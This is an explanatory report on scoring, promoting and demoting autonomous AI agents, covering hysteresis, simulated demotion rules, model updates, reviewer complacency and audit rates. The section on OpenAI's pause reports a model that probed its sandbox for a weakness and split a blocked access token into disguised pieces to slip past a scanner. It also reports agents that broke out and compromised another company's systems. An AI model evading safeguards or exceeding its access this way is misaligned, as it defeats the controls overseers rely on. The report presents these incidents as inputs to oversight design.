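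Withdrawal may also remove a service that people depend on. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's observation that terminating an agent may be impractical where it would cause heavy economic losses. Malik's network agents repair familiar faults in minutes, where engineers took hours. If the overall failure rate jumps, the whole system can fall back to giving advice while people carry out every repair. This helps if the agents are causing the failures. But a large network outage could also cause such a jump, and the fallback would then make things worse by leaving every repair to the engineers when they are busiest.

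The retailer can include this cost in its calculation. If pausing the agent during a sale would cost $5,000 a day in lost customers, the chance of a hijack that justifies a pause rises from 1% to 25%.

Fast demotion also gives outsiders a way to disable an agent, since anyone who can cause or fake a failure can trigger it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A scheme therefore needs to verify the source of an alarm, at least before doing anything staff can't quickly undo.

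None of this means operators should wait until someone feels ready to intervene. Perez cites an aviation study in which pilots broke off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required them to. He also had two language models classify reports of AI incidents. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he analysed, nobody and nothing stopped the system.

A better answer is to make the first response automatic but limited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends interventions in proportion to the severity of the problem, from slowing an agent down, to pausing and isolating it, to shutting it off. Whoever controls the agent's environment should also be ready to reverse its actions. Malik's system can demote an agent for one type of fault and leave its other permissions alone. Under *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization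 for Autonomous AI Agents*, a trading agent could lose the right to trade but continue to analyse and recommend. Its operator might respond to one minor oddity only by investigating it, while credible evidence of a severe problem would justify immediate action.

For the retailer, a limited response could mean cutting the refund limit from $200 to $20 and having staff approve the remaining steps of open cases. This requires controls that can restrict some of the agent's actions without stopping all of them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez writes that the company withdrew the models from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality.

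### Stopping an agent from switching back and forth

A scheme that changes levels quickly may also change them too often. *Eureka* (2026) describes a system of AI agents for scientific research that has this problem when it decides whether to keep a specialised agent or return to a general one. The system has only a noisy estimate of which is better, so small errors can make it switch repeatedly if it uses one threshold for both decisions.

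A refund agent with a true success rate of exactly 95% can change level often through chance alone. If staff check 100 of its refunds each week and it holds its level only in weeks when at least 95% are correct, it will pass in about 62% of weeks and fail in 38%. It will then change level about 25 times a year, although the agent itself has not changed.

Hysteresis reduces this, as it does in thermostats and Schmitt triggers (a type of electronic switch), which *Dynamic hysteresis and transitions controlled by asymmetry in potential* (2025) gives as examples. If the retailer promotes at 98% or above and demotes at 92% or below, the same agent has a 12% chance of promotion in any week at the lower level and a 13% chance of demotion in any week at the higher one, so it changes level about six times a year.

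*Eureka* uses two thresholds in the same way and derives a limit on the number of switches. A simple version of the reasoning assumes that the estimate is never wrong by more than *ε*. An agent promoted at an estimate of *a*₊ has a true value of at least *a*₊ − *ε*, and one demoted at *a*₋ has a true value of at most *a*₋ + *ε*. Between the two events, its true value must have fallen by at least

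(*a*₊ − *a*₋) − 2*ε*

If the gap between the promotion and demotion thresholds is more than twice the largest measurement error, an agent with steady performance can't be promoted and then demoted. The refund agent still is, because a weekly rate based on 100 refunds is often off by more than three percentage points, which is half the gap.

Requiring several good results in a row separates agents more sharply than requiring one. If promotion takes two consecutive weeks at 98% or above instead of one, an agent with a true rate of 95% waits 80 weeks on average instead of eight, while an agent with a true rate of 99% waits 2.3 weeks instead of 1.1. The 95% agent still passes eventually, but the long wait limits how much harm it does at the higher level.

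A *cool-down* bars promotion for a fixed time after a demotion, such as the 30 days in Sato's draft. A four-week cool-down keeps demotions below about 13 a year, however noisy the score is. It doesn't make any single decision more accurate, and its value depends on what the agent does in the meantime. If the refund agent keeps working with human approval, the retailer gains 400 checked refunds in those four weeks, but if the agent sits idle, the retailer gains no new evidence.

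### A simulated test of fast demotion

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, compared an asymmetric rule with a symmetric one in a simulation. They compute a readiness score *g* from three signals, each between 0 and 1:

*g* = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the score into six levels, from 0 (least authority) to 5 (most). At each interval, the asymmetric rule goes through three cases in order:

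1. If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, the agent drops at once to the level that matches its new score, unless it is already lower.
2. Otherwise, if the score is at least 0.05 above the upper boundary of the agent's current level, the reading counts towards promotion. Three such readings in a row raise the agent by one level.
3. Otherwise, the level stays the same and the count returns to zero.

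An agent with trust of 0.70, stability of 0.75 and risk of 0.20 has a score of 0.535, which corresponds to level 3. If trust falls to 0.40, stability falls to 0.58 and risk rises to 0.70 overnight, the score falls to 0.23 and the agent drops directly to level 1. To reach level 2, it needs three consecutive readings of at least 0.40.

The symmetric rule promotes in the same way as the asymmetric rule, but it also requires three readings in a row to demote, each at least 0.05 below the lower boundary of the current level. Shihab and colleagues also tried a rule that never changes the level and two versions of the asymmetric rule that each use only one signal.

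The experiment ran every rule on the same 100 artificial records, or traces, of 100 intervals each. The signals stay roughly steady until interval 40, when trust and stability drop and risk jumps. Recovery begins at interval 60.

| Rule | Intervals before first demotion | Intervals from start of recovery to first promotion | Promotions during recovery with trust below 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | 0 | 10.72 | 55.5% |
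| Symmetric | 2.00 | 17.14 | 48.0% |
| Asymmetric, trust only | 0 | 15.13 | 50.5% |
| Asymmetric, risk only | 0 | 2.28 | 79.5% |

The asymmetric rule demoted the agent in the same interval as the decline, as intended. It also changed levels about 3 times per trace, compared with 3.5 for the symmetric rule. The version based on risk alone was a poor guide to authority because about 24% of its promotions came during the period of bad behaviour.

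More surprisingly, the asymmetric rule also promoted the agent sooner, although both rules require the same evidence for a promotion. This is probably because it had demoted some agents further. Suppose an agent at level 3 falls to a score of 0.32. The asymmetric rule moves it to level 1, where its next promotion requires a score of 0.40. The symmetric rule moves it to level 2 and keeps it there, because a further demotion requires a score below 0.30. Its next promotion then requires 0.55, which takes much longer to reach.

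This explanation fits the individual results. The asymmetric rule made its first promotion earlier than the symmetric rule on 34 traces, by about 19 intervals on average, at the same time on 65, and never later. An earlier first promotion therefore doesn't mean the agent regained its full authority sooner. In the example, it only returns the agent to the level it had kept under the symmetric rule.

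Stricter conditions for promotion lengthened recovery. The first promotion came after 9.48 intervals when two consecutive readings were required, and after 11.74 when four were required. Raising the margin from 0.03 to 0.07 increased the wait from 9.18 intervals to 12.57. Changing the demotion threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 or 0.15 did not affect recovery. The scores fell by about 0.31 on average, far more than any of these thresholds, so the test doesn't help in choosing among them.

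The simulation also hardly tests for false alarms, the main drawback of fast demotion. While the simulated agent is stable, changes in risk can lower its score by at most 0.03 from one interval to the next, and random movements in trust and stability typically add about 0.01, so a false drop of 0.10 practically never happens. A real score based on a few checked actions would be much noisier.

### Slow declines go unnoticed

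The advantage disappeared when Shihab and colleagues spread the same decline over several intervals. They measured how long an agent held excess authority, meaning a higher level than its current score justified, during the 20 intervals before recovery began.

| Length of decline | Asymmetric | Symmetric | Level never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.81 | 9.79 | 19.85 |
| 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
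| 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
| 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

In the slow declines, the asymmetric rule did about as badly as having no demotion at all, because it responds to how fast a score falls and not to how low it gets. A total fall of 0.31 over ten intervals averages about 0.03 per interval, well below the 0.10 that triggers a demotion. Even a score that lost 0.09 at every interval could go from 0.70 to 0.07 in seven intervals without triggering a demotion.

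The rule demoted agents on only four of the 100 traces when the decline lasted five intervals, and on none when it lasted longer. The figure for the 20-interval decline is lower because the score took longer to fall below the level the agent held, not because the response was better.

The symmetric rule compares the score with a fixed boundary, so it demoted almost every agent regardless of how quickly the score declined. Demotion took 2 intervals after an abrupt fall and longer for slower declines, up to 8.85 intervals for the slowest.

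Shihab and colleagues suggest combining the two triggers, demoting an agent immediately after a sharp drop and applying a second rule when the score stays too low. They haven't tested this. If the second rule copied the symmetric one, the combined rule would behave exactly like the symmetric rule on the two longer declines, because no single drop in those traces exceeded 0.10. It would leave excess authority in place for about 10 of the 20 intervals, a clear improvement on 18. Reducing that further would require a narrower margin or a shorter run of low readings, and both increase the risk of false alarms.

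A trigger based on how fast the score falls also depends on how often the scheme checks it. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, one wrong refund lowers the weighted success rate by at most 0.02, so a scheme that compared the rate before and after each refund would never detect a drop of 0.10, even if every refund went wrong. A weekly comparison would detect that collapse but could still miss a fall from 98% to 90%, which is a drop of only 0.08. The CUSUM test avoids this problem because it adds up small signs of decline.

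### Same condition, different level

Under the asymmetric rule, two agents with the same trust, stability and risk can hold different levels if their histories differ. Shihab and colleagues summarise an earlier study that constructed different histories leading to exactly the same values of all three. In all 50 cases, the highest and lowest levels were three apart. In one example, two agents had a score of 0.536, which corresponds to level 3, but one was at level 3 and the other at level 0.

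Part of that gap would close if the agents' condition then stayed the same. Under the published rule, a score of 0.536 would raise the lower agent to level 1 and then level 2 within six intervals, but no further, because the next promotion requires 0.55. The other agent would stay at level 3, so a one-level difference could last indefinitely.

The effect also appears in ordinary simulated operation, where about half of the conditions that occurred repeatedly did so at two or more trust levels. Some of this reflects agents staying at one level for a while.

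Any scheme with hysteresis can assign different trust levels to two agents with the same score. An AWS agent with a score of 73 may be at T2 if its score rose to 73, or at T3 if it fell to 73, so a trust level isn't a reliable description of an agent's present condition. The difference may be justified if the agent at the lower level recently failed for unknown reasons, since its history may reveal something the score misses. But if the score already accounts for those failures, the scheme counts them twice. Shihab and colleagues propose letting an agent's inherited level fade after a long stable period, but they haven't tested this. A retailer could also have someone review the agents whose level and score disagree each month.

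All of these results come from synthetic signals rather than a real agent, and the comparisons between the rules, for both abrupt and slow declines, used a single stream of random numbers. The six levels carried no permissions. The weakness in slow declines would carry over to real use because it follows from the rule itself, but the numbers of intervals would be different.

### A pause and a staged return at OpenAI

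Rules for stopping AI systems rarely specify how to restart them. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other governance documents and found that only seven made the ability to stop a system a binding requirement. None fully specified when a stopped system may resume.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company withdrew a model and later brought it back. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to the model, which could work alone for very long periods. On one task, the model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on the public site GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions asked. On another task, a scanner blocked it from using an access token, so it split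 the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and gave users a clearer view of the model's actions. It also added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole rather than single actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let it continue if the alarm was false. The argument for fast demotion supports this kind of pause because it causes little disruption and is easy to reverse.

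Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out. Staff then regained limited access. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt less often.

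The model regained access after OpenAI changed the model and its controls and tested them against known failures, not after a cool-down or a run of good results. Such testing is more informative than waiting, but the published evidence is limited. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or what share of the bad actions the safeguards caught. It acknowledges that the model might not attempt the same bad action in every replay, so a clean replay could be luck.

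OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since the model's return, but didn't give the number of sessions needed to calculate a failure rate. A day later it disclosed that agents in a separate internal test had broken out of their environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, that test ran with reduced safeguards. The breakout therefore doesn't contradict the report about the restored model, but a good record under one set of controls is weak evidence of how OpenAI's agents behave under another.

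OpenAI resumed work in smaller steps after a later pause, in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company first restored a restricted way of running code, then assessed each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI still had to move a significant number of workloads to more secure environments.

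## When the agent itself changes

OpenAI retrained its long-running model before staff regained access, so the model they then used was somewhat different from the one whose misbehaviour OpenAI had recorded. Any operator that updates an agent has the same problem, because a trust score describes past behaviour and is useful only if the current agent is still similar enough to the one that was scored.

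### What a record belongs to

The retailer's refund agent combines a language model, written instructions, tools and a memory of earlier cases. Its record of correct refunds is evidence about that combination and the kinds of requests it handled. A change in any of these can alter the agent's success rate, though the retailer may still think of it as the same worker. A new model may misread receipts, an edit to the instructions may drop the rule on opened goods, and a sale may bring in product bundles that the agent has never handled.

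Robotics researchers take the same view. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, ties every claim of trustworthiness to a particular configuration, set of tasks and environment. The survey says nobody may presume that earlier evidence is still valid after a material change. It proposes six grades of trustworthiness and reserves the highest for systems that stay trustworthy while their operators change them in a controlled way.

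Calendar decay discounts evidence by its age, whether or not the agent has changed. With a half-life of 30 days, a refund the old version handled just before an update still has 98% of its weight a day later. A refund from 60 days ago has 25%, even if nothing about the agent or its work has changed since. An operator therefore needs to know what changed and when, as well as how old the evidence is.

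### Six kinds of change

Zhang and Zhang list six overlapping classes of change that can make a permission out of date. The examples here are for the refund agent.

| Class | Example | Why the old permission may no longer fit |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, instruction or stored memory | The agent may choose its actions differently |
| Capability | A new payment tool or broader credentials | The agent may be able to do things it couldn't do before |
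| Delegation | A second agent takes over address checks | The retailer never assessed the second agent |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from calculating refunds to paying them | Mistakes cost more and are harder to undo |
| Trust context | Text from a customer's email becomes a lasting rule in the agent's memory | An outsider may be steering the agent |
| Enforcement | Someone switches off the spending check | The safeguard behind the original decision is gone |

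A change of task is easy to overlook because the agent itself may stay the same. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that edits and tests code on a user's machine, then moves on to pushing the code to a shared repository or deploying it. Its model, surrounding software and list of tools are identical, but a bad deployment can take down a live service, whereas a bad edit on the user's machine affects only that copy. Five hundred successful test runs include no deployments, so they provide little evidence of how the agent will handle one.

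Their remedy is a *transition envelope*, a list of changes to the agent that leave a permission in force. The user sets this list when granting the permission. Any change outside it suspends the permission before the agent's next consequential action, even if that action would stay within the user's fixed limit. The retailer's envelope might allow staff to correct the wording of the instructions but not to replace the model. If the vendor switched models, the agent could not pay refunds until the retailer had decided again whether to allow them, even though every refund would still be under $50.

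Simpler rules tend to react too often or too rarely. A system could take a digital fingerprint of the entire agent and cancel its permissions whenever the fingerprint changed. This would catch every change, but even correcting a spelling mistake would stop the agent from working. Another rule would cancel permissions only when the list of tools changed. That would miss a new model, a new instruction and the move from testing to deployment. It could even miss a change to a tool, because a tool may keep the same name and description but call different software.

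An envelope avoids both problems only if its author anticipates the important changes and the system notices them when they happen. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often permissions stay in force after the conditions they were meant for have ended, or how often an envelope would interrupt an agent needlessly. They propose measuring both by repeating tasks before and after controlled changes. An envelope also doesn't specify how much weight the retailer should give the old record in its new decision.

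### Valid evidence that no longer applies

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* distinguishes two properties of evidence. Evidence is *valid* if it is genuine and has not expired, and *applicable* if the agent's current condition and surroundings match the assumptions behind it. Evidence must be both to support an agent's authority.

In one of the paper's examples, a trading agent learns from practice trades and rewrites part of the software around its model. Version 17 becomes version 18, which has a new skill for carrying out orders. An evaluation of version 17 is still accurate for that version, but it no longer applies to the agent now in use. It could still apply if it had been designed to cover this kind of change.

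After an update, marking the old record as not applicable lets the retailer use it again if the new version turns out badly and the old one is restored. If the retailer had deleted the record, it would have no evidence about the version it was returning to. A record can also still apply to some permissions but not others. After a change to the payment tool, earlier evidence about how well the agent reads the returns policy may still apply, while evidence about its payments does not.

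The paper tests these ideas in a prototype built on an open-source trading program, with a simulated broker. Each test is a scripted scenario that changes one condition and checks how the agent's authority changes. In the main scenario, the model, instructions, tools and credentials stay fixed while the market moves from the normal conditions covered by the agent's evaluation to unfamiliar ones and back.

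| Market | Evidence valid | Evidence applicable | Largest order | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Yes | $10,000 | Trade with real money on its own |
| Unfamiliar | Yes | No | $1,000 | Propose practice trades for a person to approve |
| Normal again | Yes | Yes | $10,000 | Trade with real money on its own |

The account owner's overall limit of $30,000 never changed. The agent didn't have to earn its authority again, which is reasonable because nothing had cast doubt on its ability in normal markets. But if the market was close to the boundary, the agent's authority could switch back and forth unless the operator added hysteresis.

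The paper's other scenarios produced these results:

- **A new model:** Replacing the model reduced the agent's authority. The paper reports only the direction of the change, not the new limits.
- **An irrelevant change:** A new colour theme on a dashboard left the agent's authority as it was.
- **Two policies, same evidence:** A cautious policy cut the order limit to $1,000 and ended trading with real money. A more tolerant policy set the limit at $5,000 and let it continue.
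- **An outdated approval:** The prototype refused an order approved before a cut in authority, and the order never reached the simulated broker.

These tests show only that the prototype follows the rules its developer wrote. The test script signaled that the market had changed, so the prototype didn't have to detect the change. The developer had also specified which evidence depended on which conditions. If a vendor changed a model without telling anyone, the old evidence would still count. The paper describes agents that learn on the job but does not test one.

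Recalculating an agent's authority is unlikely to be too slow. It took about 3.6 millionths of a second on a laptop, although that measurement used a different configuration from the trading tests and excluded the time needed to gather evidence.

### Keep, erase or discount the record

For many model updates, asking only whether the agent's old record still applies is too crude, because the new version usually resembles the old one to some degree. Suppose the refund agent has handled 379 of 398 refunds correctly when its vendor releases a new model. The retailer can keep the record, erase it, discount it, or test the new version before letting it take over.

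Keeping an agent's record after an update is the easiest option and can be the most dangerous. AWS has three rules for moving agents between trust levels, and an update triggers none of them. If AWS's trust score is an average over the last 50 actions, an agent with a score of 100 whose new version performs at 80 would keep full access for 23 actions before its score fell below 91, the bottom of the highest level. That delay may be acceptable for $20 refunds but not for deleting customer accounts.

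Erasing the record protects against a new version that has little in common with the old one. But it also resets the agent's expected success rate to 50%, the Beta model's starting assumption. Almost no retailer would expect a working agent to do that badly after an update. Erasing the record also gives the operator a reason to postpone updates, including security fixes.

Discounting is a compromise. Statisticians use a method called a *power prior* to carry evidence from earlier clinical trials into new ones. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power *a* between 0 and 1. For *s* successes and *f* failures,

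[*p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ᶠ]ᵃ = *p*^(*as*)(1 − *p*)^(*af*)

so every old success and failure counts as a fraction *a* of a new one. With *a* at one tenth, the 398 old refunds count as about 40, made up of 37.9 successes and 1.9 failures. The retailer adds the new version's results at full weight. Unlike gradual decay, the discount applies once, at the moment of the update.

The table shows how the estimate changes if the new version gets 38 of its first 40 refunds right, and if it gets only 32 right.

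| Old record | Mean at the update | 95% lower bound at the update | Mean after 38 of 40 | Mean after 32 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Discounted to one tenth | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Erased | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

When the new version is right only 80% of the time, the estimate barely moves if it uses the full record, but falls to 0.87 if it uses the discounted record, low enough to alert the retailer.

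A bad version can still pass when the old record is discounted. Suppose all 398 old refunds had been correct and the retailer wanted a lower bound of 95%. Under the Beta model, the new version would need 58 correct refunds in a row with no credit for the old record, but 18 if the old record counted at one tenth of its weight. A version that is right 90% of the time has a 15% chance of getting 18 in a row, compared with 0.2% for 58, so the shorter test is safe only if the new version is likely to resemble the old one.

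### How large the discount should be

The right fraction depends on how much updates usually change the agent. The old record can mislead about the new version through chance, which contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for *n* observations. It can also mislead because the version has changed. If the success rate typically moves by τ from one version to the next, that contributes a further τ². The old record is therefore worth *m* fresh observations, where

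*p*(1 − *p*)/*m* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + τ²

If an agent is right about 95% of the time and a change to it typically shifts that rate by three percentage points, 398 observations from before the change provide about as much evidence as 47 new ones. It is therefore reasonable to give the old observations in this record one tenth of their original weight.

Counting old observations at one tenth would be far too generous for a longer record. By the same formula, 3,980 old observations count as about 52 new ones, but at one tenth they would count as 398. No record can count as more than 53, because measuring the old version more precisely doesn't show how much the new one differs. An operator would do better to cap the number of observations it carries over than to apply the same fraction to every record. Its estimate of τ will be poor at first, since it needs to see several updates to learn how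 much they change the agent.

### Testing before release

The retailer can learn more about a new version by putting it through a *release gate*, a set of tests it must pass before it replaces the old one. The 398 checked refunds can serve as test cases, and the retailer can run the new version on them without paying anyone.

Comparing the two versions case by case is much more sensitive than comparing their success rates. Suppose they differ on ten cases, of which the old version gets nine right and the new version gets one right. The success rate then falls from 95.2% to 93.2%. If the two rates came from separate sets of cases, chance could easily explain a gap of that size. But if the versions were equally good, each of the ten cases would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the probability of at least nine going against the new version would be only about 1%.

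An equal success rate isn't enough to pass a new version either. If the old version failed on 19 foreign-currency refunds, staff may have learned to handle those themselves. If the new version instead fails on 19 gift-card refunds, its success rate is the same, but staff are now watching the wrong cases. The gate should report which kinds of refund got worse as well as the overall success rate.

Another weakness of old cases is that each customer's second message was a reply to what the old version wrote. If the new version asks a different question, the recorded conversation contains no answer to it.

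*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes extending this kind of testing to an agent's trust level. Its scheme for coding agents has five levels, from only suggesting code to merging and deploying it without supervision. The operator would repeat a fixed set of tasks on each new version and demote the agent automatically if its results became bad enough. One measure is how often the agent hands back code without checking it after its last edit. If a model upgrade raised this rate above a threshold, the agent would drop to a lower level.

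Khan and Kumar K S measured this rate in 45 sessions from one developer, with 893 episodes of code editing. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes ended without a check, with a plausible range of 17.1% to 35.7%. Of the tasks that the agent marked complete after editing, only 42.2% had been checked in between. The scheme's target for the second-highest level is at least 95%, far above the rate in these sessions.

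They have not tested the automatic demotion. Their prototype has no set of reference tasks and doesn't enforce trust levels. It also detects only that a check took place, so a failed test counts as evidence that the work is sound. Even with these gaps filled, the operator will need a large set of tasks. If the true rate is 23.4% and each run covers 100 tasks, two runs will typically differ by about six percentage points by chance. A tight threshold would therefore demote agents after harmless updates.

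### A ladder that restarts with every release

A strict reset rule could prevent an agent from ever reaching the highest trust level. *Perspective*, an unsigned web article, says that under the Agentic Trust Framework, a change to the underlying model resets the agent's trust evaluation entirely. The Cloud Security Alliance's article on the framework does not include this rule in its five conditions for promotion or its descriptions of the four levels. The rule may come from the fuller specification to which that article refers readers, but *Perspective* is weak evidence for it.

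The rule would have a large effect if an operator applied it. The framework's minimum stays of two, four and eight weeks total 98 days, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 60 days apart, in July and September 2026.

Suppose the retailer adopts a new model every 60 days and resets the agent to Intern each time. The agent becomes a Junior on day 14 and a Senior on day 42, then returns to Intern on day 60. It spends 18 days in every 60 as a Senior and never becomes a Principal, even if every version works perfectly. A single gap between releases doesn't establish a regular pace, but the agent would never become a Principal at any interval shorter than 98 days.

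A milder reset would let the agent keep its level and restart only its time at that level. The agent would then become a Principal on day 116, four days before the second update. The milder rule is riskier because an unproven version would act as a Senior from its first day. A scheme with a reset rule should specify whether an update removes the agent's level or only the evidence towards its next promotion.

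### The cost of keeping an old version

An operator can *pin* a model version, which means continuing to use it after newer ones appear. If the retailer changed models once a year, its agent could complete the ladder in 98 days and spend the other 267 as a Principal. If new releases came every 60 days, the retailer would skip about five out of six.

Whether keeping an old version is worthwhile depends on what the newer versions offer. At 100 refunds a day, the agent's autonomy saves the retailer $200 in staff time. If each mistake costs $50, a new version that made one fewer mistake per 100 refunds would save $50 a day. The retailer is therefore better off with the old version on any day when the agent would lose its autonomy by upgrading. A security weakness in the old version can reverse this result. If a hijacked agent loses $20,000 a day, a weakness that raises the daily chance of a hijack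 by one percentage point costs an average of $200 a day, which cancels the entire saving from autonomy.

Pinning the model is also only temporary, because vendors retire old models and the operator then has to switch on the vendor's schedule. Even while the model is pinned, staff can edit the instructions, the memory continues to grow, and customers start asking for new things. The model itself may also change, since Chauvin and colleagues found nearly one suspected unannounced change per service per year.

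The retailer could shorten the interruption by leaving the old version in charge while the new one works on copies of the same messages. Staff would check the payments the new version proposes, but the payment system would ignore them. At 20 checks a day, the new version could collect 299 clean observations in 15 working days, while the old version kept saving staff time. The retailer would have to pay for two models and for the extra checks. It would also learn nothing about mistakes that appear only after a payment has gone through.

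## When a good record misleads

Even when neither the agent nor its work has changed, a good record may justify less authority than it seems to. A retailer that gives its refund agent more authority because of a good record assumes that staff judge refunds correctly, that they review enough of them, and that future refunds will resemble past ones. It also assumes that the agent doesn't produce the evidence used to judge it, and that the agent would behave the same way if a good record earned it nothing. Any of these assumptions can fail while the trust score stays high.

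### Reviewers who stop looking

Most schemes count an approved action as a success. But reviewers also approve mistakes they don't notice, so the record depends partly on how many mistakes they catch. If the agent gets a share *e* of refunds wrong and the reviewer notices a share *d* of those mistakes, the recorded failure rate is *ed*. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time therefore looks 99% reliable if the reviewer catches one mistake in five. Collecting more observations makes the retailer more confident in the 99% figure without correcting it.

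Psychologists call poor monitoring of a machine *automation complacency*. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on it and found that it occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. In a related problem, automation bias, people follow an imperfect system's wrong advice or overlook what it fails to flag. Training and instructions don't prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals, so the retailer can't rely on telling staff to concentrate or on adding a second approver. The review predates agents built on language models, but an employee who approves refunds between other jobs works under similar conditions.

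In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an executive at the invoicing software vendor Basware describes the same problem, though from impression rather than measurement. People who face a few hundred unexplained recommendations by lunchtime, the executive writes, click through them without reviewing them. The executive suggests giving reviewers the reason for each referral, enough time to consider it and real freedom to refuse.

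The promotion rule in *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) requires an agent's correction rate to be low, and lower than it was three review periods earlier. The paper acknowledges that a reviewer who is losing interest can produce both results. Suppose the agent gets 10% of its work wrong throughout, while the reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes in the first period and 30% in the fourth. The correction rate falls from 9% to 3%, and the agent appears to have learned. The same inattention weakens demotion, which depends on the correction rate rising. In AWS's scheme, the rejection rate caps an agent's safety score, so a reviewer who approves everything removes the cap.

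### Planting mistakes

Weber and Taneja recommend checking reviewers periodically with planted cases, though they report no such checks in their pilot experiment. The retailer could mix 40 deliberately wrong refunds with 1,000 real ones and block payment of the planted ones. If staff flag 24 of the 40, their catch rate is 60%. If they also flag 10 real refunds, the agent has probably made about 17 mistakes (10/0.6), which makes its error rate 1.7% instead of 1.0%.

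That correction is rough because it rests on only 40 planted cases. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%, which puts the number of real mistakes between 14 and 22, before allowing for chance in the ten mistakes that staff found. The catch rate also changes how much evidence a promotion needs. If staff catch 60% of mistakes, it takes 498 observations with no mistakes found to show a 99% success rate, compared with 299 if they catch every mistake.

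Forty extra cases add only 4% to the reviewers' work, but making them realistic is harder. If the planted mistakes are easier to spot than the agent's own, staff will catch a larger share of them, and the corrected error rate will still be too low.

Another remedy is to keep operators attentive by intermittently returning control to them. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, good experimental evidence shows that this can prevent complacency. The retailer could ask staff to work out some refunds themselves before they see the agent's answer. This takes longer than approving a refund, but a reviewer who hasn't seen the answer can't go along with it.

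### Less checking after promotion

Promotion usually reduces checking, since saving staff time is much of its purpose. The agent then takes more consequential actions while the retailer collects fewer verdicts. Noticing a fall in accuracy from 98% to 90% takes about 35 checks. If staff go from checking all 100 refunds a day to checking two, those checks take two and a half weeks instead of less than a day.

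If the retailer checks no refunds, it has to rely on complaints. Underpaid customers may complain, but overpaid customers have little reason to, so an agent that only overpaid would appear to make no errors. If 4% of refunds are wrong, half of them too high and half too low, and half of the underpaid customers complain, the error rate estimated from complaints would be 1%.

Random audits avoid this bias. Staff randomly select some of the refunds the agent has already paid and check each one in full. They can audit large refunds more often than small ones if they correct for it afterwards. Suppose the agent pays 2,900 small refunds and 100 large ones in a month. Staff audit 2% of the small ones, which is 58, and all the large ones, and find one mistake among the small refunds and five among the large. Each audited small refund represents 50, so the estimate is 55 mistakes in 3,000 refunds,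 or 1.8%. Without the correction, it would be six mistakes in 158 refunds, or 3.8%. The corrected estimate is still uncertain because 50 of the 55 estimated mistakes come from a single small refund.

The right number of audits depends on their cost and the losses they prevent. Suppose an audit costs $2 in staff time, a wrong refund costs $50, and the agent's success rate falls from 98% to 90% once in every 42,000 refunds. If staff audit a share *q* of refunds, the agent pays 35/*q* refunds before they notice the drop. An extra 8% of those are wrong, which costs $140/*q*. The audits cost $84,000 × *q* over the same 42,000 refunds.

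| Share audited | Cost of audits | Cost of late detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $840 | $14,000 | $14,840 |
| 4% | $3,360 | $3,500 | $6,860 |
| 20% | $16,800 | $700 | $17,500 |
| 100% | $84,000 | $140 | $84,140 |

The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, at *q* = √(140/84,000), or about 4%. An agent that pays 100 refunds a day would then get four audits a day, and the retailer would keep most of the $84,000 that autonomy saves. If declines were a quarter as frequent, the best share to audit would be half as large.

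Auditing 4% of payments is useful for measuring an error rate, but it gives staff only a 4% chance of finding any one bad payment. The agent would have to make 17 bad payments before staff had an even chance of finding at least one. A retailer that worries about rare, expensive mistakes should check every payment above a certain size and audit the rest at random.

### Easy tasks and hard ones

Most refunds are small and simple, so a long record may contain little evidence about difficult ones. Suppose the agent has handled 1,990 small refunds, all correctly, and ten large ones, nine correctly. Its overall success rate is 99.95%, with a 95% lower bound of 99.8%. For large refunds alone, the Beta model gives a mean of 83% and a lower bound of only 64%.

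The difference matters if promotion changes the mix of work. If large refunds will make up a tenth of the agent's cases, its expected success rate is

0.9 × 0.9995 + 0.1 × 0.83 = 0.983

That is about 34 times as many mistakes as the overall record suggests, and the large ones cost more.

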